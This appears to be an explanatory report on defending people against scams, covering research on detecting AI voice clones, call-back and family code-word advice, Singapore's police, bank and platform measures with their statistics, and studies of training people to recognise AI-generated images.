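Looking for bad grammar will stop working as a way to spot scams, and it may become harmful if people take good writing as a sign that a message is genuine. An unknown sender is still a reason for caution, but scammers can disguise the sender or take over a friend's account, so a familiar name is only weak evidence that a message is safe.

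The "stop" step is harder to judge because it relies on the user noticing something wrong, usually pressure to act at once. AI also lets criminals keep up friendly conversations for weeks, so the victim of an investment scam may feel no pressure until most of the money is gone. Refusing to share a PIN doesn't help either, because victims make the payments themselves. In these scams, users need to check with someone whenever they are asked for money, however relaxed the conversation has been, and that person must be someone the scammer didn't introduce.

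## Calls that imitate a relative's voice

In a family-emergency scam, the target gets a call and hears what sounds like a relative's voice, often crying, and a story about a car crash, an arrest or a kidnapping. The caller says money is needed at once and begs the target not to tell the rest of the family. As in the Ugandan phone scams, the hurry and secrecy keep the target from checking the story. Arshad (2026) reports one such case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*.

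Before voice cloning, scammers would phone people posing as a grandchild and hope that a bad connection would hide the difference in voice. The FBI now sees them imitating a wider range of relatives and friends, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

### How common the calls are

Nobody has a reliable count of voice-cloning scams. Abertay University cites a Starling Bank survey in which 28% of British adults, or about 15 million people, said they had been targeted by one. But nearly 46% of adults in the same survey didn't know that such scams existed. Most people can't recognize a cloned voice, so many of the 28% may have counted any suspicious call.

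The survey is also hard to reconcile with reported losses. Abertay quotes an average loss of £595 per victim. If one in 100 of those 15 million people had lost that much, the total would be about £90 million. Americans reported just over $5 million in losses to cloned-voice distress calls in 2025. The American figure is certainly too low, but the gap is so large that the survey probably overstates the problem.

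### Telling a clone from the real person

To fool a family, a clone has to sound like a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of short clips to 304 people and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other. The typical listener said "same" for only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so listeners weren't just agreeing to everything.

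Another 300 people had the simpler task of saying whether each voice was real or AI-generated. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) gave similar tests to groups of 50. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments through an online game. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) had 4,100 American adults judge recordings or transcripts of calls, most of them scams.

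| Experiment | Participants | AI voices called AI | Real voices called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 4,100, including transcript readers | 70% | 24–46% |

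The 70% in the last row is weak evidence that participants could recognize AI callers, because they also took most of the human callers for AI. In the Lavan experiments, listeners instead called most voices human, and their ability to tell clones from real voices was close to zero (*d′* of 0.10 and 0.13). They did much better with AI voices that didn't copy anyone (*d′* of 1.30 in the first test). Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and other noises from all the clips, which may have taken away some clues, but a phone line removes clues as well.

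Müller and Choong compared their results with a 2021 version of the same game. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, going from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more skeptical of real speech without getting worse at hearing fakes. Skepticism can't be the whole explanation, because listeners who had only become more suspicious would also have caught more fakes. Listeners' ability to tell real from fake, as measured by signal detection, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, so the fakes seem to have improved while listeners became warier. The newer game also used different recordings, which may account for part of the change.

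Scammers often target grandparents, so it matters whether older people are easier to fool. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2021 game in which older players were. But Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77.

### When the listener knows the voice

The listeners in these experiments judged strangers' voices. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, and might notice an odd phrase or a wrong nickname. But she would be frightened, and hearing the voice through tears and over a phone.

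*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study from the German cybersecurity research center CISPA, tested staged scam calls on seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from that person's number. Together, the voice and number were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Afterward, participants in both roles thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency. They saw no immediate defense except a code word that scammers couldn't guess.

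Fourteen participants are too few to estimate what share of the public would fall for such a call. The study also didn't test code words, so the participants' confidence in them is only an opinion. But it does show that neither knowing someone well nor checking the number on the screen is dependable protection.

### AI callers compared with human scammers

Heiding and colleagues also asked participants whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might, compared with 36% for a call that used a cloned voice to imitate a sister in distress. Real targets may well pay less often, because participants were responding to an imagined situation and the figures include everyone who was unsure. But the "sister" was a stranger to the participants, which probably made her easier to refuse.

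The best AI voices did about as well as human ones. Strong stories also worked without AI. A human voice asking for a donation got 33% of participants to say yes or unsure, and one telling a scam story about a grandmother and the police got 24%. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller sounded, regardless of whether the participant believed the voice was human, so a person can suspect that a voice is artificial and still send the money.

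AI's main advantage for criminals is its low cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a scam operation paying American wages would lose money on these calls, while one using any of several AI voice systems could make a small profit. If that is right, families should expect more calls rather than unusually clever ones.

### Advice to listen for flaws

Some advice tells people to listen for a robotic tone, strange pauses or missing emotion. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn to tell human speech from AI speech. Thirty native Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, listened for about 12 minutes to recordings labeled "human" or "AI," and then judged 297 more. They were poor at telling the two apart before the training and barely better afterward.

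Listeners' brain activity did change: after training, scalp recordings showed different responses to human and AI speech within about a twentieth of a second. Yang and colleagues hope that a better course could teach listeners to use these differences. That may be possible, but the course would have to keep up with each new generation of AI voices.

The online game gave players more active practice by showing them after each clip whether they were right. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15. It stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Even this small gain may overstate the benefit of practice, because weaker players may have given up sooner.

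The cues people rely on can also mislead them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 people on 16 short clips of scam scripts, half read by AI voices and half by humans. Participants listened for pauses, "um"s, changes in pace and signs of emotion, but these cues were useless because the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions. Participants got only 37.5% of the clips right, often with moderate or high confidence. The study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result could depend heavily on those particular voices. Still, it shows that an AI voice can easily include features people associate with human speech.

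### Telling people how good the fakes are

Another approach is to change what people expect. Many listeners assume that a voice with a local accent must be human. *Eh aye*, an earlier Abertay study, found this bias mainly with the Dundee dialect.

Kirk (2026), in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, tested short messages in two experiments with 150 people each. In the first, telling listeners that AI can reproduce Scottish accents and dialects made them less likely to call a voice human. In the second, a general warning about AI deception had no measurable effect unless it also included the information about accents.

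Abertay University acknowledges that the successful message made people more suspicious but no better at telling AI voices from human ones. It still calls this kind of education the most effective way to protect people from AI voice scams. The experiments don't support that claim, because they measured how listeners labeled voices, not whether they would send money to a caller.

Acting on suspicion alone is risky because most urgent calls from relatives are real. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 such calls are fake. Listeners as accurate as those in the Barrington study would recognize six of the fakes and mistake about 323 real relatives for AI. If they acted on that judgment without checking, they would deny help to hundreds of people who needed it. Checking first would usually delay that help by only a minute or two.

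### Advice to hang up and check

The better advice is to check the story instead of the voice, as ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026) recommends. The target hangs up and calls the relative on a number they already have. This is the same idea as the "check" step in the Ugandan game, and it works however good the clone is. A scammer can copy a daughter's voice perfectly and make her number appear on her mother's screen, but faking the number changes only what an incoming call displays. When the mother dials the number herself, her daughter's phone normally rings.

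A family code word works for a similar reason, because recordings of someone's voice don't contain a secret the family has never shared in public. The word should be hard to guess, so the name of a dog the family often posts about on social media is a bad choice.

Both methods can fail. The daughter may be in class with her phone off, in which case her mother has to try the school, a friend or another relative. The caller may say that the phone broke in the crash, or threaten to hurt the daughter if her mother hangs up. A second person can then make the call from another phone. If nobody else is there, the mother can still ask for the code word without hanging up.

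A real relative who is injured or panicking may forget the word, though, so a missing word should lead to more checking, not to an immediate refusal to help. A frightened parent may also say the word first and ask the caller to confirm it, which the parent should never do.

Calling back also works against many other scams. Quartz (2026) reports that Americans told the Federal Trade Commission they lost $3.5 billion in 2025 to impostors of all kinds, including fake banks. Divided among Herley's 180 million users, that is about $19 each, or 2.7 hours' pay at the minimum wage. If a call-back habit prevented only a tenth of those losses, it would be worth about 16 minutes a year to the average user.

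The case for a code word is weaker, because reported losses to cloned-voice distress calls are so small. Even if code words prevented all of these losses, it would take nearly nine years for the savings to match the value of the two minutes or so that each person spends agreeing on one. True losses are surely higher, and some peace of mind is worth two minutes. But a national campaign would do better to teach people to call back, with the code word as an optional extra.

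### Whether families use code words

No trial appears to have measured whether family code words reduce losses. There also seem to be no good figures on how many families have one, how many relatives could recall it a year later, or how often frightened people remember to ask for it.

The evidence on whether families remember their safe words is mostly anecdotal. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, an editor describes agreeing with her parents and sister on a word based on a story about her father's childhood, and adds, "Hopefully we'll be able to remember it." A family may go years without using its word, and people usually forget things they never practice. Asking for the word now and then during an ordinary call would show whether everyone still knows it.

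Organizations recommend that families agree on code words. Researchers in Australia held workshops to test educational materials about voice scams with people who teach digital skills in their communities. The ADM+S Centre's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026) describes the project and advises families to choose a safe word or question and to check suspicious calls through another channel. It reports no effect on losses.

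Stay Safe Online, an American safety campaign, also promotes safe words and links to a simulated conversation with an AI voice. The page warns that the voice may cry or yell in unsettling ways. Adults choose whether to try it, so it is much less objectionable than a surprise drill for schoolchildren. But it could still upset people, and nobody seems to have tested whether it helps them handle a real call.

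The Ugandan trial is still the best evidence that people can learn a checking routine, but its callers were strangers, and it is easier to hang up on a stranger than on what sounds like your own child sobbing. Real losses to this scam are rare, so a trial would probably have to use staged calls like CISPA's. Researchers could randomly assign consenting families to learn the call-back routine, a code word or neither, then compare how many in each group checked before agreeing to pay.

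### Blocks and alerts on the phone

Phone companies can make it harder to fake a number. In the United States, they use a standard called STIR/SHAKEN to attach a digital signature to many calls, which vouches for the number on the screen. The signature can get lost when a call passes through older equipment, and it doesn't show whether the caller is honest. A scammer can also call from an unfamiliar number and claim to have borrowed a phone, which fits an emergency story. Blocking fake numbers would therefore remove one persuasive part of the CISPA calls, but not the imitated voice. There seems to be no public estimate of how many family-emergency scams such blocking has stopped.

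Engineers are also working on ways to confirm who is calling. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers through the call's audio. This could work well between relatives who both have the system, but it would help little with a call from a borrowed phone.

A phone can also warn its owner that a call looks suspicious. Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2026), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, tested spoken warnings on scam calls about lower interest rates or Social Security. Participants heard no warning, a short warning, or a warning that also described the type of scam. As the title states, people heeded the warnings. The study included 36 blind and 36 sighted people, so each of the three groups had only about 24 if the researchers divided them evenly. Spoken warnings can reach people who can't see the screen or already have the phone at their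 ear.

But those calls imitated companies and government offices, and people may be less willing to believe a warning about their own child. The researchers also knew which calls were scams, whereas a real alert system has to detect them. If it treats every number in the owner's contacts as safe, it will miss a scam call that displays the daughter's number.

Software is better than people at recognizing artificial voices. The detector that Müller and Choong used was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for human listeners. Its accuracy dropped to about 84% on some newer kinds of AI speech, and such detectors often do poorly on voices from systems they weren't trained on. Barrington and colleagues add that most detection tools analyze recordings rather than live calls, and that monitoring every call would raise privacy concerns.

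Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 calls used a cloned voice and the detector misclassified 5.5% of both real and cloned voices, it would catch nine of the clones and flag about 550 genuine calls. People would soon learn to ignore it. The system could reduce false alarms by warning only when the caller also asks for money, and the most useful warning would tell the target to hang up and call back. If the target still tries to pay, the bank could hold the transfer for a few hours without having to judge the voice, and the real relative may get in touch during that time.

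## How Singapore uses police, banks and platforms against scams

Singapore has gone unusually far in protecting people who have already believed a scammer. Its police share an office with bank staff, its government can fine social media companies that let scammers operate, and officers can restrict the bank account of a victim who won't listen to warnings. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, scam cases fell by 27.6% in 2025, to 37,308, and losses fell by 17.9%, to S$913.1 million (about US$710 million). The government was also running large education campaigns, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from specialists.

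### Keeping scammers away from people

Under the Online Criminal Harms Act, the government sets anti-scam rules for large online platforms. Since June 2024, codes of practice have required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the marketplace Carousell to find and disrupt scams. The government can also order a company to fix a particular problem. In September 2025 it ordered Meta to act against scammers who used videos or images of senior officials on Facebook. In January 2026 it extended the order to other people whom scammers were likely to impersonate, and told Meta to use facial recognition. The government also ordered Apple and Google in November 2025 to stop senders on their messaging services from posing as government agencies.

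A company that ignored such an order used to risk a court fine of up to S$1 million, plus daily fines. The minister presenting a new law said it would let the regulator impose penalties of up to S$10 million without going to court (Goh, 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*).

Since January 2023, Singapore has required organizations to register any name they want to show as the sender of a text message. Phones label texts from unregistered names as likely scams. Government agencies now share a single name, "gov.sg". They have sent 360 million texts under it, and no scammer has managed to use it, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). But scammers can still send messages from an ordinary number or through an app. About 450 of the cases in 2025 began with a text message, compared with 10,448 on social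 media and 9,355 on messaging apps.

Software also checks more than 600,000 websites a day for signs of a scam. The police disrupted over 52,200 malicious sites in the first half of 2026, 72% more than a year earlier. That count doesn't measure how much harm they prevented, since scammers can replace blocked sites and the increase may partly reflect a rise in scams.

### Slowing down the money

Since October 2025, major banks have blocked or held large transfers from accounts with high balances. They have also added waiting periods after a customer raises a transfer limit or changes contact details. The delay protects customers whose accounts a criminal has taken over, and it gives deceived customers time to think. When a bank phones a customer, its app can now show a notification confirming that the call is real, so the customer doesn't have to judge the caller's voice.

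Customers can also use Money Lock to set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. By June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked nearly S$49 billion, an average of roughly S$83,000 each. Once customers set up the lock, it protects the money without further action unless a scammer persuades them to unlock it.

Some victims keep paying even after the police have told them about the scam. Since July 2025, officers have been able to impose a Restriction Order, which makes banks restrict the victim's accounts and credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of about six months. The victim can apply for access to money for living expenses and bills.

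In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, the minister responsible, Sun (2025), expected the police to issue five to ten orders a month, but they issued only 18 in the first year. Officers may usually persuade victims without an order, perhaps because they can now threaten one, or they may find few of the victims who need an order before the money is gone.

Other restrictions apply to money mules, people who let scammers use their bank accounts. Scammers based abroad need local accounts because a payment to a Singaporean name looks normal. By June 2026, the authorities had restricted 1,423 money mules, who may lose access to online banking, cards and cash machines. They had also restricted another 1,439 people for supplying phone lines. The new law also lets the police order a bank, phone company or platform to disable a suspicious account before anyone has paid into it. The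 account can be disabled for up to 30 days, with one extension.

Banks can use one known mule account to find others. In a trial, each account that the police shared led the banks to at least one other account that nobody had reported. But the supply of mules is large. The Singapore Police Force's *Police investigate 257 Scammers And Money Mules In Islandwide Enforcement Operation* (2026) describes an operation that lasted only two weeks, with suspects aged 13 to 80.

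### Which scams fell and which rose

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scam cases | 51,501 | 37,308 (−27.6%) | 19,644 | 16,821 (−14.4%) |
| All losses | S$1,112.4m | S$913.1m (−17.9%) | S$500.2m | S$410.6m (−17.9%) |
| Official-impersonation cases | 1,504 | 3,363 (+123.6%) | 1,772 | 1,363 (−23.1%) |
| E-commerce cases | 11,665 | 6,703 (−42.5%) | 3,240 | 3,865 (+19.3%) |
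| Business email losses | S$88.5m | S$35.3m (−60.1%) | S$19.5m | S$57.3m (+193.1%) |

The fall in losses in 2026 may be smaller than it looks. Chua (2026), in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, reports that the police originally put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million and raised the figure after reclassifying cases. Against the original figure, losses fell by only 10%, and the police may revise the 2026 figure upward too. Most of the improvement seems to have come before 2026. If the 2025 total includes the reclassified cases, people lost about S$413 million in the second half of 2025, almost the same as in the first half of 2026.

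The percentage makes the increase in e-commerce scams look more serious than it is. About half of the extra cases involved Pokémon trading cards. ScamShield's *E-Commerce Scams Situation Report (ESSR) 1H 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in card scams to sellers who took payment months before a promised delivery date. E-commerce scams cost S$8.3 million in total, about 2% of scam losses.

Business email scams, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive, cost nearly seven times as much. Some of these criminals use manipulated video calls and tell the employee to keep the deal secret. Police classify scams by the story the victim heard, so their statistics don't show how many involved AI.

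Scammers have also found ways around the banks. At least 131 victims handed over gold bars in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025*, and the police think scammers turned to gold to avoid tighter checks on transfers. A payment hold can't stop a victim from handing over gold, but a jeweler who suspects a scam might.

### Texting people in the middle of a scam

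The police try to warn victims before they report a scam. When officers investigate a mule account, they can see who has been paying into it, and some of those people may still believe the scammer. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes an operation in May and June 2026 in which officers and five banks used software to share information about likely victims and alert them quickly. They sent 3,800 texts to 3,300 customers, and report that they stopped more than 600 scams and prevented S$38 million in losses.

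About 18% of the customers they texted therefore had a scam stopped. The others may have ignored the text, already finished paying, or never been victims. The police don't give a breakdown.

They also don't publish a formula for "averted" losses, the money victims would otherwise have paid. The annual brief divides the 2025 total of S$348 million among text alerts, visits or calls by officers, and cryptocurrency cases. Comparing the operation with two others shows how much the figure varies.

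| Two-month operation | Customers texted | Scams stopped | Losses "averted" | Average per scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2024 | 12,500 | 3,000 | S$100m | S$33,000 |
| May–June 2026 | 3,300 | 600 | S$38m | S$63,000 |
| Announced September 2026 | 2,700 | 400 | S$46m | S$115,000 |

The average potential loss averted per scam more than tripled in two and a half years. Officers may have become better at finding people who were about to lose a lot, or they may have changed how they estimate potential losses. The 2024 figures come from Mothership (2024), and those for the latest operation come from the Singapore Police Force's *Joint Operation Between The Anti-Scam Centre And Five Partnering Banks* (2026) and CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026).

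The S$63,000 average is plausible if most of the 600 people were victims of investment or official-impersonation scams, which cost an average of S$75,267 and S$66,643 per case in early 2026. But the operation also covered e-commerce, job and rental scams. If each victim would have lost the average for all scams, about S$24,400, the savings were S$15 million. If each would have lost the median, S$1,350, the savings were S$0.8 million. Some victims would also have become suspicious without a text.

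The operation was probably worth its cost even on the lowest estimate, because much of the work was automated. Ten staff at S$10,000 a month each would have cost S$200,000 over two months. To measure the benefit properly, the police could text every known victim and also phone a random half, then compare how much each group went on to pay the scammers. Every known victim would still get a warning. The police would need to record the outcomes, which they have not always done. In January 2025, Sun said that they didn't track how many of their interventions succeeded or failed.

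### The ScamShield helpline

Anyone in Singapore can call the ScamShield helpline, 1799, at any hour to ask whether something is a scam. The helpline takes around 500 calls a day, and about 84% of callers have wanted this kind of check. Operators coach callers through a possible scam, much as emergency dispatchers coach callers through CPR.

The helpline also solves a problem with the advice to check with someone you trust, which is that a relative may know no more about a fake trading platform than the victim does. If one in 20 checks with the helpline prevented a loss of the median size, it would save about S$10 million a year. This figure is only an illustration, because the police haven't published how often callers were about to pay or how often operators judged correctly.

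A victim who trusts the scammer has no reason to call. Texts from the police can reach such people, but the recipient may mistake the text for a scam, especially when so many scammers pose as the police. A protected sender name therefore also helps to show that police warnings are genuine.

### How much credit specialists deserve

The best evidence that the platform rules work comes from comparing platforms. In 2025, scam cases fell by 36.5% on the platforms covered by the codes but rose by 37.8% on TikTok, which the government didn't add until September. In the first half of 2026, cases on TikTok were 16.2% lower than a year earlier.

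This comparison is uncontrolled and may exaggerate the benefit, because scammers may have moved to TikTok when the other platforms became harder to use. Cases on Shopee, a marketplace the codes didn't cover, fell 60.4% in 2025, compared with 24.6% on Carousell. Shopee already had safety features that the government recommends, such as secure payment, so the features may matter more than the legal duty. Carousell's cases then rose 17.1% in early 2026 despite the rules.

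The police also credit Meta's identity checks on advertisers, noting that Facebook cases were about 38% lower in July to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. But cases on Facebook and its related services fell by 39.6% over the whole year, so the drop in those three months wasn't unusual.

Specialists should have the most effect when a criminal needs to break into an account, and the least when the victim is willing to pay. Some of the figures fit this pattern. Phishing losses fell by 68% in the first half of 2026, to S$9.6 million, while investment scam losses fell by only 5%, to S$169.8 million. But losses to job scams fell by 45.5%, even though those victims usually send the money themselves.

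Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of scam cases in early 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier. Better login security alone, including the passkeys Singapore introduced for its national digital identity in July 2026, can therefore prevent only a minority of scams. Specialists can still protect people who would have paid willingly by removing fake advertisements and closing the accounts they would have paid into.

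Education could also explain part of the decline. Nearly seven in ten people surveyed had seen the government's main anti-scam campaign, and 82% said it motivated them to protect themselves. Survey answers like these are weak evidence of what people do, and the effect of Britain's Stop! Think Fraud campaign faded within weeks. Singapore also ran a six-month exercise with simulated scam calls, but only about 5,000 people had taken part by August 2026, too few to affect national figures. The police say only that the decline "suggests cautiously" that both their measures and public education made scams harder.

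Some people may simply have become afraid. He Ting Ru, an opposition politician, said in *Speech by He Ting Ru On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) that most people know somebody who refuses calls from unknown numbers or avoids online banking. Such avoidance would reduce scam cases, but people would also miss calls from hospitals and make longer trips to the bank.

A worldwide decline in scams probably doesn't explain Singapore's improvement. Goh cites a United Nations estimate that losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025. That estimate and Singapore's police reports measure losses differently, but the contrast suggests that something Singapore did helped. Given the platform comparison, specialist measures probably contributed, but the effect of education remains unknown.

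### Who pays when protection fails

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, determines who bears the losses from certain phishing scams. Banks have duties such as sending immediate transaction alerts, and phone companies have duties such as filtering texts. If the bank failed in its duties, it pays. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

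The framework doesn't help most victims because it excludes payments they authorized. Phishing scams accounted for about 2% of losses in early 2026, and the framework covers only some of those scams. Members of parliament have asked the government to extend it to more scams and to cryptocurrency companies.

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom scammers trick into authorizing a transfer between British accounts. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts. Social media companies pay nothing, although many of these scams start on their platforms.

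In the first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in eligible cases. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 8% fewer of these scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%. The rule clearly gets money back to victims, but whether it prevents scams is much less certain.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework falls between the two. Banks, phone companies and digital platforms must take reasonable steps against scams or face large fines. Victims don't get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that didn't meet its duties. The latest figures cover the six months before the framework began on 1 July 2026. Australians reported losing A$554.1 million in that period, according to Information Age, a technology magazine. The number of reports fell by 11%, but losses rose by 1%.

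Australia introduced a register of text-message senders in December 2025, too late to explain that year's drop in text scams. Reports of these scams fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, according to the consumer group CHOICE. Over the same period, losses to scams on websites and social media rose by 21%, which suggests that scammers had moved there.

### Objections and replies

AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026) reports that Parliament passed Singapore's new law unanimously, but several members worried about how the police would use it. One concern was privacy, because the police can now share information about a suspicious account with banks, phone companies and platforms on weaker evidence than before, without telling the account holder. Goh replied that notifying account holders would alert criminals, that misusing the information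 is an offence, and that the police will keep it only as long as they need it.

A bank may close an innocent customer's account on its own initiative after receiving the customer's name from the police, and the customer would then have to appeal to the same bank. Members asked for an independent appeal channel outside the police and for public statistics on orders and appeals. The minister promised to consider publishing statistics, but didn't commit to an independent channel.

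Mistakes can also block honest payments and websites. The Singapore Police Force acknowledges that the new bank checks could affect legitimate transactions, but doesn't report how many. Goh said the police had received only six requests for reconsideration after more than 70,000 website blocking orders in 2026. The low number is reassuring, but it doesn't measure the error rate, because some owners may not have noticed the block or known how to complain.

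Freezing a bank account does more harm than blocking a website, since the account holder may be unable to pay rent. People under the longer restrictions for money mules can still withdraw money at a bank counter and receive their salaries, but someone whose account the police have disabled must apply for living expenses. Local banks also agreed to offer a basic account, starting in October 2026, to nearly every citizen or permanent resident whose account they had closed.

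Restriction Orders raise the question of paternalism most directly, because they stop adults who have broken no law from spending their own money. One member proposed letting people opt out. Sun answered that the orders are a last resort and that responsibility returns to the individual once they expire. An opt-out would probably defeat the purpose, since a scammer could tell the victim to use it. The time limit and the small number of orders make them easier to defend, but they also affect people who share an account with the victim. The banks told the government that they couldn't easily exempt joint accounts that require every holder's consent, even though those are harder for a scammer to empty.

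Another objection to refunds is that customers will take less care if somebody else bears the loss. Goh gave this as one reason for hesitating over a national fund for victims. The number of British cases fell after refunds became compulsory, which is somewhat reassuring, although it might have fallen further without them. British banks can also refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100 from each claim. Because £100 is a fifth of a £500 loss but only 0.5% of a £20,000 one, the deduction does little to make people careful with their life savings, and the fear and shame of being deceived probably do more.

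## Training people to recognize AI-generated faces, images and video

A bank can hold a suspicious payment, but it rarely sees the profile picture or video that led the victim to trust the scammer. Much public advice therefore tells people to inspect pictures for signs of AI. Recent experiments show that people can learn to do this better, sometimes in under an hour. Most gains are modest, though, and researchers have rarely checked whether they last. The largest gains were on faces made by generators that are now several years old.

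Most lessons use one of two methods. Flaw-spotting teaches people to look for specific mistakes, such as a six-fingered hand or a shadow pointing the wrong way. Impression-based training teaches them to judge a face as a whole, for example by how symmetrical or memorable it is.

### Looking for flaws

The simplest way to teach people to spot flaws in deepfakes is to give them a list of tips, but an early trial found that this made no difference. In *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, Somoray and Miller (2023) showed 454 people 20 short videos, half of them deepfakes. One group first read ten tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin on the cheeks looked too smooth. This group classified 61% of the videos correctly, compared with 60% in the control group. With this many participants, the trial would probably have detected a gain of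 three or four percentage points.

Later lessons worked better when they showed people what the flaws look like. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated, and many returned two weeks later to judge 15 more.

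| Lesson | Fakes called fake | Real images called real | Fakes called fake after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game of finding the error | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Explanation of how generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

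Only the two lessons with plain tips brought a statistically significant gain. Part of the apparently large benefit of adding example images is response bias. The signal detection measure of discrimination, *d′*, calculated from the group averages, was 1.28 with no lesson, 1.44 with written tips and 1.49 with examples. Compared with people who read the tips, people who saw the examples were therefore mainly more willing to call an image fake, and barely better at telling fakes from real images.

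Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't make people more skeptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive. The results for the lesson with examples are compatible with no harm, but also with a drop of nine percentage points in the share of real images that people recognized as real.

After two weeks, none of the lessons had a significant effect. The two groups given tips were still about five points ahead of the control group, but only about 130 to 145 people remained in each, too few to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. The benefit had probably shrunk but not disappeared.

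### Thirty minutes with intelligence analysts

A longer lesson for professionals appeared to avoid the problem of added suspicion. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 US government analysts. Before the training, the analysts were about as accurate as the public had been on similar images. Each analyst judged 40 images, watched a 30-minute presentation on common flaws, and judged 40 more. The presentation included 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, some with ordinary photographic defects, so that the analysts would learn not to treat every oddity as a sign of AI.

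Kamali and colleagues report that analysts' accuracy rose by nine percentage points from 72%. They attribute most of the gain to analysts no longer calling real images fake. Accuracy rose by 14 points on real images but only four on AI-generated ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This pattern would be unusual. In an earlier study they cite, by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by five.

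The paper's regression results suggest a smaller, more ordinary gain. Half the analysts judged image set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse.

| Group | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A first | 72% | 73% | +1 point |
| Set B first | 68% | 78% | +10 points |

Both groups received the training, so the best estimate of its effect is the average of their two changes, about 5.5 points. The reported nine points is the difference between the changes, which mostly reflects set A being easier than set B. The same averaging gives a gain of about eight points on AI-generated images and three on real ones.

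The paper's signal detection analysis, which does average the two groups, supports this reading. The analysts' *d′* rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and they became slightly more inclined to call images AI-generated. So the training probably improved their judgment, and it didn't make them noticeably worse at recognizing real images. But there was no untrained group, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the first 40 images. Nobody tested the analysts again later.

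### Judging the whole face

Scammers can get around flaw-spotting by discarding any picture with a visible flaw, such as a hand with six fingers. Impression-based training relies on traits that are harder to remove. An image generator learns patterns shared by millions of photographs, and as Scientific American explains, the faces it produces tend to drift toward the average. They are more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real faces, but less expressive and less memorable.

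People can see these differences but tend to interpret them the wrong way. They take well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces for real and suspect odd-looking ones, which are more likely to be real. As a result, they sometimes do worse than chance. This also helps explain why training can work so quickly. Someone who gets 35% of yes-or-no answers right could get 65% by reversing every answer, without noticing anything new.

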